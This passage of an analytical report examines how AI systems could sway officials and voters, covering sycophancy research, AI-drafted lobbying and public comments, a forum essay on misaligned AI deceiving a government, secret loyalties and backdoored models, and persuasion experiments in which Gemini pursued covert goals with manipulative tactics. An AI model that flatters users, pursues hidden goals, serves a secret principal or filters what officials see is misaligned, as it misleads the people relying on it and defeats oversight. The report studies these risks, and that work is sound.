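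In the *Science* version of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. All 11 models were sycophantic to some degree (Fortune, 2026). The human answers in the 2025 version came from top-voted forum replies and professional advice columns, which may be blunter than what a friend or a civil servant would say.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic version were about one point more convinced that they had been right than the other participants, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain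 these results.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues point out that this gives developers little reason to remove the flattery, and that training a model on users' ratings can increase it. The 2026 version covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that a single conversation was enough to have an effect. According to The Decoder, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the answer came from an AI weakened the effect.

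These experiments were about quarrels and did not test promises about the future. Still, if the spokesman asks a sycophantic model a leading question and gets a comforting promise, he may trust the answer more because it pleases him, and take it to a minister who also hopes it is true.

A model can also flatter a person while disagreeing with her. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user says she thinks she did something wrong, and the model tells her she did what was right for her. If a minister typed that she might be reckless to drop the rule, the model could tell her she was showing leadership. She might take the answer for an independent opinion because it contradicted her.

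### Why officials want reassurance

Almost anyone would like to hear that the lights will stay on, but the minister has extra reasons to welcome the promise, including the next election. Suppose dropping the rule creates a 10% chance of a major blackout each year and the election is two years away. The chance of no major blackout before the election is 81%, so the promise will probably still look true when people vote. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 65%.

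If she keeps the rule, voters may also blame her for every slow repair. If she drops it and the grid fails, she can say she relied on the company's assurances. Keeping engineers on call costs money every year, and believing they are unnecessary makes it easier to cut them from the budget.

The official's staff may not correct her if they also want the promised savings. Bénabou's *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* extends models of wishful thinking from individuals to groups, where they can help explain groupthink. A civil servant who has already planned how to spend the money has a reason not to examine the promise.

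Voters may reward the official for repeating a comforting promise. Engelmann and colleagues cite studies that found populist politicians who promise easy fixes get more support in areas with weak economic prospects. This is consistent with wishful thinking, though voters in those areas may have other reasons to want change. In some stories about AI takeovers, prosperity quiets the opposition, but a believable promise of prosperity might win support before any prosperity arrives.

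These pressures don't always favour reassurance. An official whose career could survive years of delay but not one spectacular accident may prefer warnings, because they justify her caution.

### Fear as the opposite appeal

Reassurance is often true, and alarm can also be used to manipulate people. In the example of uneven checking, 70 of the 100 comforting reports were correct, so an official who rejected them all would be wrong more than twice as often as one who believed them all. Somebody who wanted to keep the rule, such as an engineer afraid of losing his job, could frighten the minister with the worst change an engineer ever refused. If he let her think such changes were common, he would mislead her in the same way as the list of dark nights.

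People look harder for reasons to reject bad news, so frightening them may not persuade them. A manipulator can reduce this problem by offering relief straight away. The spokesman might describe a hospital losing power on a January night, then promise that dropping the rule will prevent it. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking when people faced a loss but not when they faced a gain, so the fear might make the promise easier to believe, though they did not test such a sequence.

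Checking comforting and alarming reports equally is best for the minister only if both kinds of error do equal harm. Suppose 30 reports of each kind are false, and that an unchecked false alarm does one unit of harm while an unchecked false reassurance does five. Checking 20% of the comforting reports and 80% of the alarming ones leaves 126 units of harm. Checking half of each leaves 90, and checking 80% of the comforting reports and 20% of the alarming ones leaves 54. She should therefore choose which reports to check by how much harm an error would do, whether or not she likes what they say.

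### What evidence a promise needs

The minister could first ask the spokesman to restate his promise as a forecast, with a probability, a date and a definition of failure. She should also ask for every similar promise the company has made, including the ones that failed, since a few successes mean little unless she knows how many promises there were.

The minister would learn little from one winter without a major blackout. Suppose the company puts the chance of such a winter at 99%, a sceptical engineer puts it at 90%, and she thinks each equally likely to be right. After one such winter, she should be only 52% confident in the company's figure. A major blackout would cut her confidence to 9%, but it would already have caused harm by then.

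She can test the promise sooner by counting something that happens often, such as engineers refusing dangerous changes. If the AI no longer needs engineers to check it, they should find very few dangerous changes to refuse over the next three months. In the earlier example, engineers stopped 45 in a year, or about 11 every three months. If they stopped 11 this autumn, she would know before winter that the promise was unsafe to rely on. The engineers would have to keep the count themselves. Even then, a low count would be weaker evidence than a high one, because a capable AI might propose safer changes while it was being watched.

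A financial guarantee would give the company a reason to be careful about what it promises. It would have less influence on the AI that wrote the promise, because the AI has no money to lose. Compensation also can't undo a death in a hospital without power.

The minister should ask similar questions of an engineer who predicts disaster: how likely it is, by when it would happen, and what she should expect to see before then if he is right.

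## How officials come to depend on AI advice

Asking for forecasts, counts and lists of past promises takes time, and someone must be able to judge the answers. The minister has little time and is not an engineer, so she relies on her staff, who may rely on an AI. Officials can come to depend on a source this way without deciding to, and people who wanted something from governments exploited this long before chatbots existed.

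### Why one official matters so much

Laws often leave a choice to one person or a small board. Southern California's air board rejected its clean-heat rules by 7 votes to 5. The agency had estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives, according to Canary Media. Two members could have reversed the result by changing sides. In a referendum with five million voters split in the same proportion, more than 400,000 would have had to do so.

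Voters' mistakes also partly cancel out, as long as they make different ones. Some will overestimate the danger of dropping the sign-off rule and others will underestimate it. If the minister gets it wrong, nobody else's mistake offsets hers. Parliament could restore the rule, and a court might find that she had ignored evidence, but both would take months, and the people involved may have read the same briefing.

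Influencing an official has always taken a lot of time and money, which protected less important officials. In an opinion piece, *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI*, Kremidas-Courtney (2026) points out that an intelligence officer can cultivate only one relationship at a time, while a chatbot has no such limit. An AI could therefore try to influence even the deputy head of a licensing office, who would never have been worth a lobbyist's time.

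### Help as a form of influence

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by giving them research, political intelligence and labour, rather than buying votes or changing minds. Legislators don't have time to pursue all their goals, so they get further with the ones they have help with. This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, which would make little sense if their job were to convert opponents.

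Suppose the minister's office has 20 working days to spare before the summer. She sees some merit in dropping the sign-off rule, but slightly prefers to keep it and pay for an engineer to be on call all night. Preparing either reform would take 20 days. If the AI drafts the bill to drop the rule, along with the cost estimates and answers to likely questions, that reform takes 4 days and leaves 16 for something else. She may well choose it, even though her opinion of the rule hasn't changed.

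On Hall and Deardorff's account, offering a draft wouldn't work on a minister who firmly opposed the reform, because she wouldn't use it. She would also know that a lobbyist had an interest in the result, whereas an AI that helps her office with everything doesn't look like an interested party. The AI could favour one reform by drafting it excellently and drafting the alternative less well, and her staff would probably assume that the alternative was harder to draft. Their own views may also change, since the co-writing experiments found that people move towards the opinions of an assistant they write with.

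Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. The usual explanation is self-interest, such as the hope of a well-paid job in the industry later. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak argued that financial regulators can also, without expecting any reward, come to see the world as bankers do. When the merits of a question are hard to judge, people lean towards the views of those they identify with, those whose status they respect and those they see often.

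An AI seems badly placed to gain influence through shared identity, since it has no background in common with officials, such as a university. It has a better chance through status and frequent contact. If it answers hard questions well, officials may come to respect it as they would a brilliant colleague, and they may consult it more often in a day than they speak to an engineer in a year. Colleagues can add to its influence too, because once everyone in the office uses the AI, an official who keeps questioning its advice may look slow or old-fashioned.

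Kwak's theory is hard to test, because a regulator who agrees with an industry may simply have heard a good argument. The same is true of an official who agrees with an AI. Her agreement would be stronger evidence of dependence if it continued after the AI's reasons got worse.

### What officials ask chatbots

Nobody outside government knows much about what ministers type into chatbots. AlgorithmWatch looked into this in Germany, Switzerland and the UK, and found one real success in obtaining such records. New Scientist had used a freedom-of-information request to get seven questions that Peter Kyle put to ChatGPT while he was Britain's technology secretary. He asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The British government rejected other people's requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

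AlgorithmWatch then asked for the prompts of Germany's chancellor, digital minister and research minister. The digital ministry denied that its minister used chatbots in an official role, and the research ministry gave much the same answer. The chancellery's answer was overdue when the findings came out. The chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had already said publicly that he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, including specific wording. He didn't name the tool.

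The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, says he gives the chatbot unstructured thoughts, asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result and then repeats the process, usually four or five times. This is closer to writing with an assistant than to looking something up. If the chatbot has a slant, each round gives him another chance to absorb it, but also to notice it.

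Officials below ministerial level use AI tools widely. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its own staff, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. That is about five messages per user each week, which suggests that most people used it only occasionally. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that the US federal government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. Congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as everyone else, for background research, memo drafts, bill summaries and replies to letters.

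Because real prompts are hard to get, AlgorithmWatch wrote its own, based on what official guides recommend. These guides often tell staff to give the chatbot context, such as which minister a briefing is for. In the test mentioned earlier, the prompt asked a model to reply to two emails about regulating AI, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and one from the office of Merz, who is centre-right. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and told Merz's office that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation, with "medium" confidence each time.

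AlgorithmWatch presents this as the effect of switching the politician, but the emails also stated different worries. Esken's office was worried about big companies entrenching their power, and Merz's office about the burden of complying with new rules. The prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the model may have been responding to these worries and not to the names. The test therefore can't isolate the effect of the name, but the result is still not reassuring, since officials state their minister's worries all the time.

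In another test, the researchers changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when they attributed it to a research institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, but at 0.58 when they attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that the foundation was unlikely to have made that argument.

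People often give a statement more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, and with good cause. If the grid company told the minister that its engineers had prevented several disasters, she should take it seriously, because the company would save money by getting rid of them. A model that discounts out-of-character statements might give this one less weight just when it was most informative. Some suspicion is reasonable, though, because a quotation that doesn't fit its supposed author might be fake, and the model had no way to check.

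These tests were small, and the effect didn't appear every time. Sometimes the model pointed out that the question was pushing it towards an answer. The researchers used language models to grade many of the responses and read only some themselves. Still, the tests show that an official can ask for evidence and get an answer that contains no false statements but whose conclusion depends on how she asked. Much of the guidance that AlgorithmWatch reviewed tells officials to check for errors, which wouldn't reveal this.

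### When machines write to officials

An AI can also reach an official through her mail. For *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed thousands of American state legislators letters about several policy issues, some written by people and others by GPT-3. Legislators were only slightly less likely to reply to the letters from GPT-3.

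A reply doesn't show that an office agreed with a letter, because many offices answer with a standard text. The experiment also did not test whether the letters changed any votes. But the results suggest that offices mostly failed to spot the machine-written letters, or didn't mind them, and GPT-3 was far weaker than current models.

Genuine constituents now use AI too. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian, quotes a caseworker for a British MP who estimates that half of the emails her office receives involve AI. The head of an association of council lawyers says that complaints to local councils used to run to about two pages and that most are now around ten times as long. Even if nobody is manipulating anyone, an office that receives 20 pages where it used to receive two will be tempted to have an AI summarise them. If it does, the summaries will determine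 which complaints the official notices.

Some campaigns send comments in the names of people who never agreed to them, and it is surprisingly difficult to prove that AI wrote these comments. In the best-known case, staff at Southern California's air agency contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments, and only five replied. Two said they had sent the message and three knew nothing about it. With so few replies, the true share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who answered were typical. Canary Media reports that the agency also received a message thanking its executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written.

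CiviClick, the software firm that delivered the comments, denies using AI for them. The consultant who hired it said the platform "made the ultimate difference", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that agency insiders also thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. It also lists other pressures. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

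A similar dispute arose in the San Francisco area, where ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not written letters sent to the air regulator in their names. The business group behind that campaign also denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). In August, California's legislature passed a bill against knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. CiviClick says it supports the bill.

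The clearest evidence of AI changing someone's message comes from The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, in which a woman describes testing a campaign website. The site, run by a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities, offered to help Californians write to the state's attorney general about a merger between two film studios. She typed a short message thanking him for trying to block the merger. The site produced a letter under her name that urged him to drop his opposition and described a memory of being out of work, which she had never mentioned.

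She could review the letter before sending it, so it would have misled the attorney general only if she had sent it without checking it carefully. A spokesman for the group called the letters "AI-assisted" and declined to say who was paying for the campaign. He later admitted that her experience had "uncovered something that should not have happened", she reports in The Contrarian's *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*. The survey on the site then closed. A person who sent such a letter without reading it closely would be an unwitting spokesman for a principal she couldn't identify.

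Faking public support doesn't require AI. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* describes a Bloomberg investigation of more than 12,000 comments supporting a US Labor Department plan for retirement savings. The comments followed five templates, and some carried the names of people who had died. They were recognizable by their identical punctuation and line breaks, but a language model could have worded each one differently.

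How much a flood of comments achieves depends on who reads them. Marcum and Paine, who have read comments in government, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that American law requires federal agencies to consider the substance of the arguments, but not how many comments they receive. Under this rule, the ten-thousandth letter making the same point should add nothing. But the Californian board's members are elected or appointed politicians, who may reasonably care how many people are angry.

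A single good comment can still matter a great deal. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on American federal rules, found that when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11–26% of the time. An AI trying to influence a federal rule might therefore do better with one precise, well-informed comment than with 20,000 emotional ones.

The study also compared language models' suggestions for changing proposed rules with what real commenters had said. The models mostly repeated points made by government bodies and industry, and rarely those made by labour unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person didn't reduce this imbalance. If officials use similar models to draft rules or read comments, the rules may favour industry even though no company has asked for it. Some American agencies are already experimenting with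 AI in rulemaking, and former federal officials warn that courts could overturn the results, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

### The argument from earned trust

All of this concerns fairly weak AI, much of it with no aim of its own. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in early 2026, examines what a much stronger AI could do if it were trying to deceive a government. The essay considers systems that do every remote job better than people and speed up AI research a hundredfold. It assumes that nobody has prepared defences and that different AIs may help each other.

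The essay's example is a politician whose AI tells him that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician's chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has criticised the adviser's record in a report, and voters have written letters demanding what the adviser told the politician to ignore. The AI has shaped all of this evidence. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available.

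The argument has four steps:

1. Officials will adopt AI, and their staff, voters and newspapers will use it even if they don't.
2. The AI will usually be right and useful, so officials will learn to trust it.
3. It will summarise and filter what they read, so they will see less that contradicts it.
4. People who try to correct a false belief will mostly fail.

The author concludes that such an AI could convince most people of something slightly outside what they would normally accept, for example that the adviser is disloyal, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

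There is already good evidence that officials use AI. In January 2026 the American defence secretary announced that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. But officials can use an AI without deferring to it, and five messages a week to Redbox, the British government's AI assistant, doesn't look like deference.

For the second step, the author lists what shapes people's beliefs, including a source's track record, the views of colleagues and authorities, repetition, self-interest, comfort and evidence. A trusted AI could exploit almost all of them. The author thinks a person's effort to find the truth is the hardest to exploit, but expects most officials not to make that effort.

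A good record justifies some trust in the AI's competence, but perhaps not the trust in its loyalty that the minister also needs. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her AI is incompetent, a 45% chance that it is competent and loyal, and a 5% chance that it is competent and secretly working for someone else. An incompetent AI gives sound advice 80% of the time and a competent one 99% of the time. The disloyal AI behaves just like the loyal one until the sign-off rule comes up.

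After 20 pieces of sound advice, the chance that the AI is incompetent has fallen to about 1%. The chance that it is loyal has risen from 45% to 89%, but the chance that it is disloyal has also risen, from 5% to 10%. Loyal and disloyal AIs were equally likely to give her this advice, so it doesn't help her tell which kind she has. She would learn more about the AI's loyalty from its advice on questions where a disloyal AI would want to mislead her and where she could check the answer.

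The third step seems plausible wherever an official already reads summaries. It would be less of a problem if she regularly spoke to people who disagreed with the AI, such as engineers, and took them seriously. The author doubts that she would take them seriously. In the essay, someone who has lost his job because of the lie comes to the office to protest, and the politician treats him as one voice against many.

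The fourth step is the least certain. The author points out that tobacco executives insisted for years that smoking was safe. This shows that correction can be slow, but not that it fails, and the executives also had money at stake. In the West Midlands police case, correction took only weeks, partly because anyone could look up the football match and find that it had never happened. A misleading selection of true facts would be harder to expose.

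The author thinks competing AIs could help by exposing each other's lies, but says they might collude or never get to see each other's work. An official who watched two AIs accuse each other might also dismiss the accusations as a glitch. Officials who responded by distrusting all AI would work more slowly, and the author expects them to lose out to rivals who still trusted it.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 41% chance of holding, which would still be far too high a risk for a government.

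#### Is it persuasion or deference?

A commenter on the forum replied that governments already cope with biased advisers. Technical experts exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political leanings, and politicians trust them too much or too little. The commenter said this causes problems but has not destroyed democracies, and expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless decisions became too complicated for officials to understand, even with advisers arguing against each other, and the default choice became catastrophic. The commenter also doubted that developers would let their AIs speak freely about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are safe.

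The author answered that human advisers have done limited damage because each could influence only a few decision-makers, and because those decision-makers still did most of the important thinking themselves, such as asking what an adviser stood to gain. An AI that served a whole government as assistant and trusted expert would weaken both protections. The author also conceded that such an AI might not need to be especially persuasive, because most of its influence would come from being useful and controlling information.

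The commenter then agreed that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs as capable as those the author had in mind, but thought it misleading to call this persuasion, since the temptation would come from the AIs' competence.

Dependence seems to be the right word for the danger, and the choice of word affects which remedies might work. Training AIs to write less stirring prose might help if the danger were persuasion, but the minister would still depend on the AI because nobody in her office can tell her whether it is wrong about the grid.

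The commenter's comparison is also weaker when advisers use the same AI. Human advisers' biases differ, so a minister can weigh a cautious engineer's advice against that of an economist who wants to save money. If both draft their advice with the same AI, she may hear two opinions with the same slant. The comparison is still useful for spotting trouble, because it directs attention to whether officials understand their choices and hear real disagreement. If they do, the government probably has time to notice a bad adviser, whether human or AI.

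### Loyalties that are hard to find

An AI could betray an official's trust without having aims of its own. It could be secretly loyal to a hidden principal, as in one version of the power-grid case. *AI Integrity*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes secret loyalty from two simpler ways of corrupting a model.

A model could have a systematic bias, such as a consistent sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. Dave Banerjee, writing for the institute's compute policy team, asks readers to imagine every government employee doing policy research with such a model. He says this would be bad but relatively easy to detect, because the slant would show up consistently. A model could also have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when a specific trigger appears. In a 2024 experiment that the Foundation for American Innovation describes, models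 wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024.

A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty uses its own judgement to advance its principal's interests whenever it finds an opportunity, and it doesn't need a trigger to do so. If the grid AI were loyal to a foreign government, it might slant a briefing one month, leave a name out of a summary the next, and give good advice in between.

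Testers could detect a frequent bias in a model's answers, but would struggle to detect a backdoor or an occasional slant. Suppose they ask a model 1,000 questions about whether to relax various safety rules, and an unbiased model would favour relaxing them half the time. A biased model that does so 60% of the time would give about 600 such answers instead of 500, a difference far too large to be chance. If a backdoor responds to one question in a million, the testers have only a 0.1% chance of triggering it. If a secretly loyal model slants its answer to one question in 500, they will see about two slanted answers, but each will look like an ordinary mistake.

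Testers who suspect a particular principal can do better by asking the same question twice and changing only who benefits from the answer. Without a suspect, they may need to look inside the model. The Foundation for American Innovation cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but a team that could only ask the model questions, as is the case for most outside auditors, failed.

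Researchers have built secretly loyal models for study, but these favour their principal only under specific conditions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that, in at least some tests, auditors who could only question these models failed to tell them from ordinary ones. It also describes an apparent loyalty in a public product. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a model can favour somebody without its users being told, but it isn't evidence that anyone has deliberately built a secret loyalty into a model that governments use.

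Somebody also has to want to find the loyalty. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the American executive branch has good reason to look for models that favour a developer or a foreign power, but little reason to look for models that favour the executive itself. The government agencies able to test for such loyalties all belong to the executive. The executive also awards contracts that AI companies compete for and controls export licences for the chips they need, so companies might try to please it without being asked. The foundation would give the testing to a body that answers to Congress.

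The same gap could exist in the minister's country. Her ministry would want to know if the grid AI were loyal to the grid company or a hostile state, but the people in charge of testing it might not want to find out that it was loyal to the prime minister.

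## How far AI can shift the views of a population

The energy minister answers to voters, so an AI that failed to convince her could try to convince them instead. Researchers know much more about AI's effect on ordinary people than about its effect on officials. In experiments, a roughly 15-minute conversation with an AI can change people's opinions considerably, but AI seems to have changed them very little in real campaigns so far.

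### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far of AI against human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI that argued for it. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

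The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it. All figures are in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
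| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still did better on all ten topics, and none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

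The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI an extra 21.3p, more than three times as much. Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is easier than changing one's vote, so this is weak evidence about larger decisions.

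### What happens at human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues held another version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), though the data are compatible with a small lead for either side.

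The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be chance.

This suggests that studying the AI's methods would not make the grid company's spokesman much more convincing. If he had to type replies to the minister while the AI advised him, he would probably do about as well as a good debater.

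But the spokesman can use a prepared text. The humans in the experiment had to write every word on the spot, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. In a conversation of typical length, the unrestricted AI wrote six replies, or about 1,760 words, which the spokesman could read aloud in about 12 minutes at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. He could also leave the text on the minister's desk, in which case its length wouldn't be limited by how fast he speaks. The human-speed result therefore applies mainly when she asks something the text doesn't answer and he has to improvise.

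A spokesman who reads from a script can't use the AI's ability to respond to each objection, and studies differ on how much that ability adds to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study in *Science* that Hackenburg also led, compared conversations with fixed messages that an AI had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another, so a fixed message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Argyle (2025) tested four kinds of AI persuasion and found no evidence that interaction, or tailoring the message to the reader, made it much more persuasive than a single generic message. On either result, a script would keep most of the effect, provided that hearing it from a person doesn't weaken it, but neither study had a human read the AI's words aloud.

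The experiments also leave out the spokesman's relationship with the minister. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were all strangers to each other and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. This could help or hinder the AI. A spokesman whom the minister has trusted for years might convince her with an average text, but if an engineer she has trusted for just as long disagrees with him, even an excellent text might not persuade her.

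### Many claims, whether or not they are true

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that persuasion seems to depend on how many claims a persuader makes, whether or not they are accurate.

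People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from true ones.

The researchers can't say why more claims persuade better. Each one might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If that last explanation is right, the spokesman's list of dark nights persuades partly by its length, and the minister would do well to ask for the three most important entries instead of all forty. The finding also comes from comparing groups that differed in other ways, such as how quickly they replied.

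The *Science* study supports the same conclusion. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) describes it as probably the largest public study of its kind, with more than 42,000 British participants, 19 language models and several hundred political issues. Opinions moved by around 10 points on average. Models that packed more facts into their answers were more persuasive, whereas tailoring the answers to a person's attitudes and background added little. The chatbots became less accurate as they pushed harder, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

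A study in *Nature*, also from 2025, had chatbots argue for one of the leading candidates during real election campaigns and measured how voters' views changed. PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen* reports the results by country. Among more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shifts were about 10 points.

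David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, told AFP (*AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025) that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and about one in 25 in the United States also changed how they planned to vote, though he added that stated intentions are not the same as actual votes. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand thinks the models were probably repeating a pattern in their training text.

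Americans' views may have shifted less because they already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Few voters have thought about whether an engineer should sign off on switching operations, so their views on that question might be easy to change, and just as easy to change back.

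Rand also warned that an argument can mislead by using true claims out of context, as the spokesman's list of dark nights did.

### Covert goals and manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges while it pursued a covert goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in the rest they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

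IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that Gemini used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only the covert goal. Some participants' beliefs shifted in both cases. Participants could act on their conclusions, for example by signing a petition or investing part of their bonus in a fictional fund.

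Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make the AI more successful, so an official could not judge its influence by counting the emotional appeals in its briefings. The model had the most effect on financial decisions and the least on health, possibly because its safety training made its answers about health cautious and repetitive. Indian participants often responded differently from British and American ones, so a result from one country may not hold in the official's.

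### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, and 2,782 people rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people received another £1 about four and a half months after the charity conversation, the AI and the canvassers no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

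An effect of 1.9 points after ten months is small, but it is surprising that one 14-minute chat had any measurable effect after so long. That the effect lasted also makes it less likely that people had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

Fading protects people only if they decide after the effect has worn off. If the minister signs the order a week after the briefing, any doubts she has by the following autumn will come too late to affect that decision. To sway voters, a persuader would have to time the message for the last weeks of a campaign or keep repeating it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

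### Why real campaigns show so much less

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested repeated persuasion in an eight-week experiment with 3,160 participants. One group got a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group got an ordinary chatbot, and a third got an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

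Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument.

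This small effect is the most direct evidence against the idea that an AI could covertly change the views of a whole population, and it deserves more weight than the larger effects measured in laboratory conversations. It is less reassuring about the minister. A likely reason for the small effect is that most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The sign-off rule comes up all the time in the minister's work, so an AI that slanted only its answers about the rule would have many more opportunities to influence her.

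Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, makes a similar argument about attention. He thinks persuading someone is the easy part, while getting their attention is hard and changing a settled view is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI makes the conversation almost free, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half, so getting people to listen must account for much of the cost.

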